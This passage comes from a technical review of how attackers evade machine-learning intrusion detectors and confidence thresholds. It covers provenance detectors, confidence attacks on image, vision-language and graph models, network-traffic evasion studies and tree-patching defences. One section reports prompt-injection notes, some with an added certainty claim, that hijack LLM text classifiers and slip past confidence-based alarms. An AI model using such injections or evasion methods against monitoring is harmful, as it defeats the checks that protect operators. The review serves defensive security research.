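Host-based detectors can also miss attacks that don't try to evade them. *ORTHRUS* (2025) starts from the observation that companies remained reluctant to adopt provenance detectors even though researchers had reported near-perfect accuracy for them. ORTHRUS learns normal behaviour by predicting the types of events between nodes in a provenance graph. Its designers also wanted alarms to identify the programs and files involved in an attack, so that analysts would not have to search a huge graph for them.

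Reported detection rates depend partly on how researchers count detections. ThreaTrace reportedly caught 12,848 of 12,852 malicious nodes in Cadets, one of the DARPA recordings. But Wang and colleagues counted a malicious node as caught if ThreaTrace flagged it or any node within two steps of it, reasoning that an analyst would inspect the surroundings of each alarm. The figure can therefore include malicious nodes that passed the ratio test.

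Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues tested several detectors under stricter conditions in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (August 2026). They counted only the malicious programs that a detector had itself flagged. They set each threshold at the highest anomaly score of any normal program in separate validation data, so nothing from the test period could influence it.

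The table gives their results for ORTHRUS and for Magic, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of a graph. F1, which runs from 0 to 1, again combines the share found with the share of alarms that are correct. The last column gives results for a simple allowlist, which flags any program whose name or location did not appear in the training data.

| DARPA recording | ORTHRUS: AUC | ORTHRUS: F1 | Magic: AUC | Magic: F1 | Allowlist: F1 |
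|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 0.84 | 0.005 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.021 |
| FiveDirections | 0.84 | 0 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.006 |
| Trace | 0.89 | 0 | 0.997 | 0 | 0.107 |
| Theia | 0.53 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.273 |

Magic's results on Trace show how a detector can rank attacks almost perfectly and still find none. With an AUC of 0.997, about 300 out of 100,000 normal programs would score higher than a typical malicious one, so a threshold set at the highest normal score would miss it.

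Lowering the threshold sometimes helps. When Guerra and colleagues reduced the threshold of their own detector, Theseus, to 60% of its original value on the Theia dataset, its F1 score rose from 0.25 to 0.62, while its false positive rate rose only from 0.01% to 0.03%. On the Cadets and FiveDirections datasets, the detectors whose thresholds they varied still found few malicious programs, because too many normal programs had similar scores.

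The allowlist had the highest F1 on all four recordings at the chosen thresholds. It would be a poor defence on its own, because an intruder can use programs that are already installed. But its results show that a detector can do well on these recordings without learning anything complicated about behaviour.

Guerra and colleagues did not test ThreaTrace or FLASH, and they switched off a part of ORTHRUS that relied on scores from the test period. Their results therefore do not refute the published figures for those systems, but they show that an operator cannot determine from an AUC such as R-CAID's how many attacks a threshold chosen in advance would catch.

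### Robustness tests on a poor recording

Several research groups have also used Cadets to test whether detectors are robust to mimicry. *Incorporating Gradients to Rules* (2024) found that FLASH withstood such an attack "to some extent", while the paper's own rule-based detector was unaffected. In *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025), the researchers added 4,000 edges, and the correct detections of a detector based on a large language model fell from 15 to 14 while its false alarms rose from zero to three. *ProvAgent* (2026) reports stable performance for a detector that checks whether a program's behaviour fits its identity.

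These results agree with FLASH's, but Cadets is poorly suited to testing detectors that rely on names and descriptions. Guerra and colleagues found that only 24% of its descriptive fields were filled in, and that nearly 225,000 programs shared just 130 commands. They warn that adaptive attacks on such recordings may expose flaws in the data instead of showing how a detector would respond to a realistic attacker. They recommend fixing the recordings first, then attacking each detector with a method designed for it.

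## Can a classifier's confidence be manipulated without changing its label?

Researchers have changed the confidence of image and graph classifiers without changing the label, often by altering the input only slightly. These experiments test score thresholds more directly than most of the attacks on host-based detectors did, because the researchers targeted the confidence score itself.

### Three aims of an attacker

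An attacker who alters a classifier's input may want to change the label, for instance so that a stop sign seen by a car's camera is classified as a speed-limit sign. The attacker may instead want to keep the label and change only the confidence score, so that a system that refers doubtful cases to a person doesn't refer this one. Or the attacker may start with an out-of-distribution input, which should score low, and try to make it score like a normal one, usually without minding which known label it gets.

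Label-keeping evasion combines the last two aims. For example, a flood of traffic from a smart switch is unlike the switch's training data, but the attacker needs the classifier to give it a high score. The classifier must also label it "switch", because the operator knows which device sent the traffic.

A defence that withstands attacks on the label may fail against attacks on the score. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tested a detector called OSAD, whose designers had evaluated it only against attacks on the label. When the researchers altered familiar images to change their labels, OSAD still separated them from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of 0.81. The AUC fell to 0.54, close to guessing, when they attacked the detector's score instead.

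Having to keep the label unchanged may not limit an attacker much. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared attacks that could change a language model's answer with attacks that could not. Both kinds shifted the model's stated confidence by similar amounts.

### Reversing the order of the scores

In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) attacked five neural networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They made small changes to the 50,000 test photographs that lowered the network's confidence score when its label was correct and raised it when the label was wrong. They kept only changes that left the label as it was, so each network's accuracy stayed the same.

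They measured the damage with the area under the risk-coverage curve, which describes a user who accepts only the predictions with the highest scores. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted, and risk is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. The area is the average risk over every possible coverage, so a lower value is better.

The worst possible value follows from the network's error rate *e*. If every wrong prediction scores above every correct one, the risk is 100% until the coverage reaches *e*, and *e* divided by the coverage after that. The average is then

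$$\int_0^e 1\,dc + \int_e^1 \frac{e}{c}\,dc = e\left(1+\ln\frac{1}{e}\right)$$

In the table, a "small" change alters each colour value by at most 0.5% of its range, and a "larger" one by at most 5%. The values for random order and the worst order are calculated from the error rate. The network EfficientNetB0 mislabelled 22.3% of the photographs, so its worst possible value is 55.8%.

| Condition | Average risk for EfficientNetB0 |
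|---|---|
| No attack | 6.9% |
| Black-box attack, small change | 18.5% |
| Scores in random order | 22.3% |
| Black-box attack, larger change | 30.1% |
| White-box attack, small change | 55.3% |
| Worst possible order | 55.8% |

An attacker with full knowledge of the network (a white-box attack) could put the confidence scores in almost the worst possible order with changes too small to notice. Across the five networks, these small changes made the average risk seven to eight times worse. The black-box attack, which lacked that knowledge, needed changes up to ten times larger to make it 3.5 to 6.5 times worse.

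Even the black-box attacker could query the target for labels, knew the correct label of every photograph, and developed the changes on ten networks of their own, all with a design called ResNet50. Small changes raised the average risk about sixfold for a ResNet50 target and about threefold for the four targets with other designs. An intruder would also have the correct labels, since they already know which traffic is malicious.

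Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output that learns when to decline to answer. In one version, the error rate among accepted predictions rose from 0.7% to about 8%. Averaging the scores of several networks weakened the attack but did not stop it.

Adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, gave limited protection. Against white-box changes of at most 0.05%, an adversarially trained EfficientNetB0 had an average risk of 14.5%, half that of the ordinary version. At 0.5%, the two were equally bad. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that the training concentrates on changes large enough to alter the label. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma (2024) also skewed the confidence of image classifiers without changing their labels, using only a few queries. Obadinma found that a wide range of defences still had significant limitations.

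### When the whole answer stays the same

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to models that answer questions about pictures. They changed only the picture, by at most about 3% of the range of each colour value, and required the model's full answer to stay identical. They tested four models on three sets of questions and estimated confidence in seven ways, ranging from the probability of the words in the answer to classifiers trained on the model's internal activity.

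Before the attack, the typical AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was between 0.72 and 0.83. Afterwards it was 0.09 or lower for every model and set of questions, so wrong answers nearly always received higher confidence than right ones. An attacker who did not know which answers were right had to guess from the model's original confidence. For the two confidence measures tested this way, the typical AUC fell to between 0.29 and 0.44, which is still worse than chance.

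The researchers also split the AUC under attack into two parts:

$$A_{\text{adv}} = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

Each comparison pairs a right answer with a wrong one. *A*_same is the AUC for pairs in which both answers use the same words, such as "yes" to two different questions, and *A*_cross is the AUC for the other pairs. The weight *w* is the share of pairs with the same words. A class threshold corresponds to *w* = 1 because it compares normal and malicious inputs that were all given the same label, so the label can't help separate them.

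On InternVL3.5-2B, one of the four models, *A*_same fell almost to zero even for the confidence measure most resistant to the attack. Only one of the 84 combinations of model, question set and measure stayed above 0.5, at 0.52.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tested a threshold set to accept 10% of wrong answers before the attack. Under attack, it accepted up to 85% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. A separate model that checked the answers resisted the attack only when the attacker had no access to it.

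### Changing a graph

The provenance detectors in the previous section work on graphs, which an attacker cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts because a connection either exists or does not. In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked graph neural networks by adding and removing connections. ThreaTrace's network belongs to this family.

Lowering a score without changing the label was difficult, because a single connection could make another class the most likely. Raising the score was much easier, and a simple attack brought it to nearly 1. An intruder would usually want to raise the score. Dang and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who connects to trusted accounts in a network of payments to make a classifier more confident that the fraudster is legitimate. However, their attacker knew the whole model and could remove connections, which a program on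 a monitored computer cannot do.

### Making unfamiliar inputs look familiar

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tested a range of out-of-distribution detectors. The familiar data was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and the unfamiliar images came from eight other collections. The attacks changed each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3%.

A detector based on the largest softmax probability of a modern network had an AUC of 0.975 without an attack. The AUC fell to 0.172 when the researchers altered the unfamiliar images, and to 0.002 when they altered the familiar ones as well. Altering only the unfamiliar images also reduced the AUC of a detector based on Mahalanobis distance from the training data, from 0.995 to 0.495.

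Raising a classifier's confidence on an unfamiliar input can be harder than lowering it on a familiar one. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports attacks on networks that were trained on handwritten digits and estimate their own uncertainty. Making the networks certain about pictures of letters took more effort than making them uncertain about digits.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed a defence called ATD, which trains a detector on attacked versions of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Its AUC fell only from 0.943 to 0.862 when they altered the unfamiliar images. Later researchers have improved on ATD, but they also tested it on the harder task of telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs that shows 100 other kinds of object.

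*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) uses a small artificial example to explain why robust classification is not enough. A network trained to keep its labels under attack became robust around familiar data, but an attacker could still alter unfamiliar data so that the network gave it high confidence. The network resisted both kinds of attack only after training on both. The paper applies this idea to real images.

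Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) report the strongest results, for a detector called AROS, in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*. They train the network so that its internal representation of a slightly altered input moves back towards that of the original. In their tests, they altered familiar and unfamiliar images together, so the table has no AROS figure for unfamiliar images alone.

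| Detector | Unfamiliar images | No attack | Unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | Eight collections | 0.975 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Eight collections | 0.995 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ATD | Eight collections | 0.943 | 0.862 | 0.693 |
| ATD, retested by Lyons Keenan and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 0.801 | 0.605 | 0.350 |
| HALO | CIFAR-100 | 0.834 | 0.675 | 0.489 |
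| AROS | CIFAR-100 | 0.882 | – | 0.801 |

An attack adapted to AROS lowered its AUC further, to 0.764. Robust training therefore helps considerably against small changes to images, at least in the designers' own tests. Caution is warranted because ATD's results looked much weaker on the harder images and, as far as is known, nobody has independently retested AROS.

A detector with a good AUC can still make many errors at a fixed threshold. With the threshold set to classify 95% of one group of images correctly, AROS misclassified 39% of the other group without an attack and 45% under attack. Mirzaei and Mathis found that ATD's error rate rose from 47% to 86% under attack.

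Operators who cannot retrain a network have fewer options. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) describes one that adds random noise to an input 25 times, takes the median score, and gives extra weight to high scores that vary little. Under the strongest attack on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUC of the largest softmax share from 0.038, which means it ranked almost everything backwards, to 0.527, which is little better than guessing.

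### A 5% alarm target for text classifiers

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, studied programs that ask a language model to sort text into categories. Anyone who writes part of the text can insert words that make the model choose a different category, an attack called prompt injection. This attack changes the label, but the program has no independent way to check it. A natural safeguard is to raise an alarm when the probability of the chosen category is low.

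The test used news articles with four possible topics and covered three general language models and two "decision models" that only choose among given options. The split-conformal rule set each threshold using separate, untampered articles, with a target of alarms on 5% of normal inputs.

The score looked promising as a ranking. Across 15 planted texts, its AUC for separating successful attacks from normal answers was 0.92 or 0.93 on all five models. The table shows the results at the actual threshold in the larger of two tests on news. The plain note states a false category, and the second version adds one sentence claiming that the category is certain.

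| Language model | Plain note: AUC | Plain note: attacks missed | With certainty claim: AUC | With certainty claim: attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 0.90 | 36% | 0.74 | 95% |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.92 | 54% | 0.73 | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.90 | 53% | 0.65 | 99% |

Against the second note, the threshold was no better than an alarm on a random 5% of inputs, which would also miss about 95% of attacks. The attacker did not need to query the model or know the threshold. The extra sentence also made the attack change the label of every eligible article, instead of 30% to 65% of them.

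The AUC stayed well above 0.5 because most normal answers had probabilities extremely close to 1. In the smaller test, the attacked answers typically had probabilities between 0.96 and 0.99, lower than most normal answers. But the threshold had to accept the most confident 95% of normal answers, which put it between 0.62 and 0.72, so it typically accepted the attacked answers too.

The result for the plain note depended heavily on the calibration data. When Yao and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 calibration articles for gpt-6-luna, the share of attacks missed was usually between 24% and 64%. Raising the alarm target from 5% to 10% still left 86% to 100% of the attacks with the certainty claim undetected.

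The notes changed the decision models' labels less often, but the threshold still missed 77% of the second note's successful attacks on one decision model and 59% on the other. On the language models, clear rules that separated the article from the instructions worked much better than the threshold. When the researchers put these rules in the part of the request reserved for the developer, the second note succeeded only 1% to 3% of the time.

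### From pictures and text to network traffic

Intrusion detectors such as Magic can also rank an attack as less normal than typical traffic without blocking it, which can happen whenever both scores lie on the same side of the threshold. AdIoTack's threshold for the Chromecast is 0.74, so an attack that scores 0.80 passes even though an average minute of normal traffic scores 0.90.

The success rates of image attacks do not carry over to network traffic, because the attackers work under different limits. Image researchers allow only tiny changes so that the picture still shows the same thing to a person. Nobody looks at network traffic this way, so an intruder can change some measurements enormously. But the traffic must still do harm, and the intruder can add packets but not remove those the device has sent. Robust training against small changes to every input, such as a 3% change to every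 pixel, might therefore offer little protection against a flood that multiplies one measurement by a thousand.

Most of the image attacks calculate how the score responds to a slight change in each pixel. A random forest's score often does not respond to a slight change, because it changes only when individual trees change their votes, so AdIoTack had to search for suitable combinations of measurements instead.

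The simplest attack on the text classifiers, adding a sentence that claims certainty, also would not work on a forest classifier whose input is packet counts. On a home network, a wrong label raises an alarm in any case, whereas the news program cannot recognise a wrong label.

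## How much must an attacker know and control?

The attacker in AdIoTack had a copy of the forest, knew its class thresholds and the start time of every window, and could send traffic from inside the home. Few intruders would have all of this, so how well the laboratory results predict evasion in practice depends on what an intruder can learn about a detector and what traffic they can send.

### What an attacker may know

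NIST (2025) sorts attackers by knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its design and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to send inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker is in between, and might know a model's design but not its learned parameters, or know which features it uses and have data similar to its training data. NIST considers knowledge of the features important in cybersecurity because detectors compute features from raw data before classifying it.

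These levels do not cover thresholds or time windows. The last two columns of the table apply them to a detector like AdIoTack's.

| Attacker | Model | Features | Class thresholds | Timing of windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| Grey-box | Partly known, or imitated with similar data | Often known | Estimated | Estimated |
| Black-box, sees answers | Unknown | Guessed | Unknown, but each answer gives a clue | Guessed from the answers |
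| Black-box, sees nothing | Unknown | Guessed | Unknown | Unknown |

An attacker probably doesn't need to know the exact thresholds. Seven of AdIoTack's nine devices have thresholds at or below 90 votes out of 100, so an attacker who could reliably get 90 votes could pass as any of those seven. Getting those votes without access to the decision trees is harder. In ThreaTrace's test, an attacker with only the training data had almost no success.

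*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) considers an intruder who already controls a computer on a company's network. This intruder is unlikely to obtain the model, because it runs on a protected machine that few other computers can contact. Anyone who took over that machine would also have more direct ways to reach their goal. The intruder could realistically know some of the features, since most network detectors measure similar things. The paper concludes that the most realistic attacker changes real traffic, knows some of the features, and has neither the training data nor any feedback.

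A household detector may be easier to imitate than a company's. An attacker can buy the same model of smart switch and observe its normal traffic, and if one supplier sells the same detector to many homes, the attacker can buy that too. But in Pashamokhtari's thesis, models trained in one home performed worse on data from other homes, so an imitation could mislead the attacker. No known study has tested how well an imitation predicts which traffic will pass a class threshold.

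Knowledge of a model also goes out of date when the model is retrained. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023, last revised March 2026), elShehaby and Matrawy retrained three detectors daily and attacked them with full knowledge. Attacks based on the current model greatly reduced accuracy, but attacks based on the previous day's model left all three detectors over 90% accurate. The experiment covered only three days of one dataset. A household detector may keep the same model for months, which gives an attacker much more time.

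### Learning from a detector's answers

Black-box attackers who can query a classifier often work by trial and error. NIST distinguishes attacks that use the classifier's confidence scores from attacks that use only its final decisions. With a class threshold, the decision is either an alarm or no alarm, and an attacker who sees only that decision cannot tell from an alarm whether the label was wrong or the score too low.

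An intrusion detector normally sends its alarms to an administrator, so the intruder sees neither its scores nor its decisions. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks* describes three exceptions. The detector may automatically block the traffic it flags, which lets the intruder see what gets through. The intruder may also gain access to the detector's logs, or buy the same commercial product and experiment on it privately.

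Some attackers might probe a detector through indirect signs, such as how quickly a system responds. According to elShehaby and Matrawy, these signs are unreliable because they vary with network load and hardware. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, argue that even limited success in probing a detector could seriously compromise it, but they note that frequent probing can trigger alarms.

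Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras assumed that the attacker learns whether each attempt was detected, for instance because a blocked request receives no reply. A version of their early study at the University of Edinburgh, *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, first appeared in 2020. They trained three neural networks on a public collection of normal and malicious traffic, which reached about 98.7% accuracy. They then tried to disguise 50,000 malicious connections with five methods developed for image classifiers.

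The attacks changed only 22 features, each by at most 20%. Most of these "time-based" features describe the gaps between packets, although a few are average packet or byte counts. The most successful attacks made a detector label 35.7% of the malicious connections as harmless. Averaged over the three detectors, the five attack methods succeeded between 17% and 31% of the time.

The results varied greatly with the kind of malicious traffic. Two kinds of flood almost never got through. For another attack, which overloads a server with slow requests, most of the methods succeeded over 90% of the time against one detector and never against another.

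The most efficient method needed an average of 357 queries, and the least efficient needed about 95,000. Queries are easy to make on stored data, but a detector like AdIoTack's makes only one decision per device each minute. At that rate, 357 queries would take six hours and 95,000 would take more than two months. The failed attempts would also raise alarms. At a false positive rate of 9%, one device would normally cause about 32 alarms in six hours. If half of the 357 queries raised alarms, there would be about 180, which an operator might well notice.

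Zhang and colleagues tested only the label, but they also published the average score for "harmless" among their successful attacks. It ranged from 57% to 93%, depending on the method and the detector. With two classes, the label changes at 50%, so many of the disguised connections scored only slightly above that. For two of the methods the average was 59%, so no more than about 38% of their successes could have reached the 0.74 threshold that AdIoTack uses for the Chromecast. A threshold would therefore have stopped many of these attacks, but an attacker who knew about it could have continued the search after the label changed. The study does not show how often that would have worked.

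### From a row of numbers to real traffic

Like most research on evading network detectors, the Edinburgh study edited features after a program had extracted them from traffic. An intruder can do this only by controlling that program. Otherwise, they have to send packets that produce the feature values they want, which is harder.

Feature values must be consistent with one another. If an attacker adds packets, the byte count also rises, and so does the packet rate unless the connection lasts longer. Some features also depend on someone else. Zhang and colleagues changed the gaps between reply packets, among other features, but those gaps depend largely on the computer that sends the replies.

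Attackers also cannot withdraw packets they have already sent, so AdIoTack's attacker sometimes had to wait for the next minute. An attacker who controls a whole connection can at least plan to send less.

Above all, the attack must still work after its traffic is altered. Vitorino (2023), in *Realistic Adversarial Machine Learning to improve Network Intrusion Detection*, a master's thesis at the Polytechnic of Porto, argues that an adversarial example can fool the detector and still fail as a cyberattack. Altered traffic has to be valid, meaning that a real network could carry it, and coherent with the kind of attack it belongs to. For example, if an attack works by keeping a server's connections open for a long time, shortening them might produce valid traffic that the detector accepts, but the server would no longer be under attack. AdIoTack guarded against this by requiring a minimum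 attack volume.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate*, a 2026 Brazilian conference paper by Espindola, Santin and colleagues, measured how often edited features contradict one another. The researchers used a neural network that had correctly detected 4,788 records of denial-of-service attacks, which aim to overload a system. Each record had 49 features, 24 describing timing and 25 describing volume. They changed each feature by at most 10% of its range, using two standard white-box methods, one of which works in repeated steps.

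They then checked relationships that must hold in any real connection. For example, the average packet length must lie between the shortest and the longest, and two fields that both record the total number of bytes must match. All the original records passed these checks. The table shows how many altered records evaded the detector and how many of those failed at least one check.

| Features changed | Simpler method: evaded | Of these, contradictory | Repeated steps: evaded | Of these, contradictory |
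|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing only | 61% | 2% | 60% | 56% |
| Volume only | 72% | 98.7% | 81% | 99.97% |
| Both | 61% | 98.5% | 81% | 99.8% |

When the researchers changed volume features, nearly every record that got past the detector was one that no real connection could have produced. The success rate did not reflect this problem. With the simpler method, changing only timing features worked as often as changing both timing and volume features, but changing only timing produced few contradictions, while changing both produced them almost every time.

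The list of checks was short, so a record that passes them may still describe traffic an attacker could not send. The results also do not rule out evasion by real traffic. Espindola and colleagues also altered packets and extracted the features again. None of the resulting records contained a contradiction, but they did not measure how many of those records evaded the detector.

AdIoTack's live test avoids much of this criticism. Its attacker's near-complete knowledge is a bigger reason for caution than the realism of the traffic.

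### An attack without access to the detector

Debicha and colleagues (March 2026) studied an outside attacker who never sees the detector's output. The attacker builds an imitation of the target's network, trains a substitute detector on the imitation's traffic, and prepares attacks that get past the substitute, hoping they also get past the real detector. The method makes malicious traffic resemble the average traffic of a chosen class, in this case harmless traffic.

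The researchers divided the detector's 13 features by how much control an attacker has over them. The attacker can directly change three features, which are a connection's duration and the numbers of packets and bytes sent. Five others, such as the packet rate, follow from these three. The attacker cannot control the last five, which include the size of the replies. The method keeps the altered values within valid ranges and is meant to keep related values consistent.

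Debicha and colleagues tested the attack on two public datasets of traffic from networks of connected devices. They gave half of each dataset to the attacker and half to the defender, and each side trained four kinds of classifier. Before the attack, every model scored above 90% on the usual measures of detection. Under attack, the defender's average detection rate fell to 49% for a nearest-neighbour classifier, 52% for a single decision tree, 53% for a random forest and 64% for XGBoost, a gradient-boosting model. XGBoost's detection of distributed flooding attacks fell from 100% to 14% on one dataset and from 96% to 38% on the other.

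These effects are large for an attacker who never queries the target, but the attacker's data came from the same recordings as the defender's, and both sides used the same features. The researchers call the attack black-box, though under NIST's definitions the test is closer to grey-box. elShehaby and Matrawy make a similar objection to an earlier attack by Debicha's group, which they say gives the attacker half of the target's training data. Ennaji and colleagues write that attacks prepared on a substitute often fail to transfer in network traffic because features differ between networks. An outsider whose substitute matched the target less closely would probably do worse.

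The attack also had to achieve only the label "harmless", whatever the score. The table compares this test with the others.

| Study | Knowledge in the test | What the researchers altered | What counted as evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdIoTack | White-box | Features and live traffic | Expected device label, with a score at or above its class threshold |
| Zhang and colleagues | Black-box, with an answer to every query | Features | The label "harmless" |
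| Debicha and colleagues | Close to grey-box | Features | The label "harmless" |
| Espindola and colleagues | White-box | Features | An attack score no higher than a fixed limit |

Only AdIoTack tested class thresholds. Espindola and colleagues came closest among the other studies, because their detector raised an alarm whenever the probability of an attack exceeded 0.30. With two classes, this is the same as accepting "harmless" only when its score is at least 0.70. But their network had learned from labelled attacks and used a single threshold for all traffic.

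### Have real intruders done this?

As far as is known, there is no documented case of a real intruder deliberately evading a deployed intrusion detector that uses a threshold on classification scores. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harm involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) report no concrete evidence that an intruder has evaded a network detector using gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to small changes in its input.

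Apparent real-world attacks often turn out to be research. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposed real-world examples, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Researchers had carried out some of these without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. NIST describes how researchers evaded commercial malware detectors and an e-mail filter, and says these demonstrations did not lead to attacks in the wild.

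People do evade other deployed classifiers, usually by simple means. NIST reports that ID.me, a company that verifies identities by face recognition, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. Some wore masks, and others used deepfakes or pictures of someone else.

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a working detector for phishing websites. In July 2022 it could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. Most were unlike anything in its training data. According to NIST's account of the study, which puts the number of uncertain pages at 4,600, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images, and showed no sign of having calculated the changes.

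This is useful evidence about real attackers, but it comes only from pages that the detector scored as uncertain. A page with a confident "harmless" score would not have reached the experts, so the study could not show how often attackers get such a score, which is the outcome that matters most for a score threshold.

One explanation for the lack of cases is that evasion like AdIoTack's takes more effort than it is worth. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers choose the easiest method that works. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-placed teams relied entirely on their own expertise. An intruder may also have to get past several defences. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. Many homes probably have no detector of this kind, so an intruder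 who wants to flood a website can use devices in those homes.

The other explanation is that defenders would not notice a successful evasion, because it raises no alarm. If the detector stores only packet and byte counts, investigators also have little to examine afterwards. Suppose each successful evasion had a 5% chance of being discovered and published. After 20 independent evasions, there would be a 36% chance that nobody had published one. After 200, the chance would be less than 1 in 10,000. If discovery and publication are that rare, a lack of reports is good evidence against widespread evasion but weak evidence against occasional evasion.

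The cost explanation is more convincing for floods, because a flood's victim notices it and may be able to trace some of the traffic back to a home where the detector raised no alert. The theft of a password or a few files may go unnoticed, so evasion could more easily go unrecorded. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

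## What reduces the problem, and at what cost?

### Why a higher threshold is not enough

The simplest response to an attack that scores above T_d is to raise T_d. Raising AdIoTack's thresholds to each device's average score would require 86 votes out of 100 instead of 68 for the Belkin switch, and 90 instead of 74 for the Chromecast. An attacker would then have to recover more of the votes lost to a flood.

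Setting thresholds at the class average causes many false alarms, because many normal minutes score below it. In Pashamokhtari's data from 26 devices, such thresholds discarded 26% of correct predictions on later traffic. The same share of AdIoTack's 12,960 daily checks would be about 3,370 false alarms a day. With a limit of 90 votes for every device, at least 59% of the LiFX bulb's normal minutes would raise an alarm, by Chebyshev's inequality.

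A higher threshold also does nothing about unbounded features. The Samsung camera's threshold is already set at all 100 votes, yet AdIoTack's search found SYN reflection traffic that met it. Once a flood has enough votes, the attacker can make it larger along an unbounded feature without losing any.

### Adding the missing upper limits

Pashamokhtari and colleagues therefore repaired the trees without changing the thresholds. Their method, which they call patching, repairs a trained forest without retraining it.

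For each type of device *d*, the program looks up the highest value of each measurement *f* in any minute of the training data. It then adds a test just before the leaves that carry the device's label:

$$x_f \le \max_d(f)$$

An input that passes the test reaches the leaf, and the tree votes as before. An input above the limit goes to a new leaf labelled "malicious", so the device loses that tree's vote. If this happens in enough trees, the score falls below T_d or the label changes, and either raises an alarm.

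Patching has two variants. Essential patching adds an upper limit where the path to a leaf checks a measurement only against a lower limit. Additional patching adds a limit on a chosen measurement to every leaf, even if the path to that leaf never checks it. The table shows both applied to the invented tree described earlier.

| Measurement | Original path to "camera" | With essential patching | With additional patching for clock synchronisation |
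|---|---|---|---|
| Packets sent | More than 40 | More than 40, up to the camera's recorded maximum | More than 40, up to the camera's recorded maximum |
| Name lookups | At most 3 | At most 3 | At most 3 |
| Clock-synchronisation packets | No limit | No limit | Up to the camera's recorded maximum |

Additional patching gives a guarantee for the measurement it covers. If every "camera" leaf has the limit, a minute in which the measurement exceeds that limit gets no votes for "camera", and the attacker cannot gain any by adjusting other measurements.

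The researchers tried the patched forest on attacks that had passed the original one, at volumes from 100 to 1,000 packets a minute. Essential patching alone detected every SSDP reflection attack and 86% of the high-volume SYN reflection attacks. They then added a limit on the number of packets sent to the internet to every leaf, which produced these results:

| Attack | Packets a minute | Detected |
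|---|---|---|
| SSDP reflection | All volumes tested | 100% |
| SYN reflection, low volume | Below 200 | 63% |
| SYN reflection, medium volume | 200 to 700 | 75% |
| SYN reflection, high volume | Above 700 | 100% |

The patched forest detected 92% of the attacks overall, but that figure depends on the mix of attacks in the test. If the two kinds of attack had equal weight in it, the forest detected about 84% of the SYN reflection attacks.

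The SYN attacks that still passed after patching averaged 117 packets a minute across the devices, and the largest, through the Chromecast, reached 636. The original forest did not limit the rate. To send a website 100,000 packets a second, an attacker would need about 6,000 devices if each sent 1,000 packets a minute, but about 51,000 if each sent 117. A large flood is therefore still possible after patching, but it takes more devices.

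Low-volume attacks pass because the limit is based on the device's busiest recorded minute. A camera that sometimes streams video keeps a high limit while it is idle, so an attack can send traffic then without exceeding the limit. The Chromecast probably leaves the most room for attacks because it also streams video. The limits also don't help against thefts that need very little traffic.

### When the repair causes no extra false alarms

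The patched forest treats normal traffic exactly as before if the training data includes the highest normal value of every measurement the patch limits. Any later minute of normal traffic that exceeds a recorded maximum may raise a false alarm. Pashamokhtari and colleagues consider these maximums easy to record for household devices but hard for computers and phones, whose traffic depends on their users.

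With enough training data, the limits should add few alarms. If AdIoTack's nine devices contributed equally to its 668,415 training records, each supplied about 74,000. If traffic did not change over time, each measurement would exceed its highest training value about once in 74,000 minutes. Limits on all sixteen measurements would then add fewer than three alarms a day across the nine devices. A firmware update that makes a device busier could cause far more, until somebody raised the limit.

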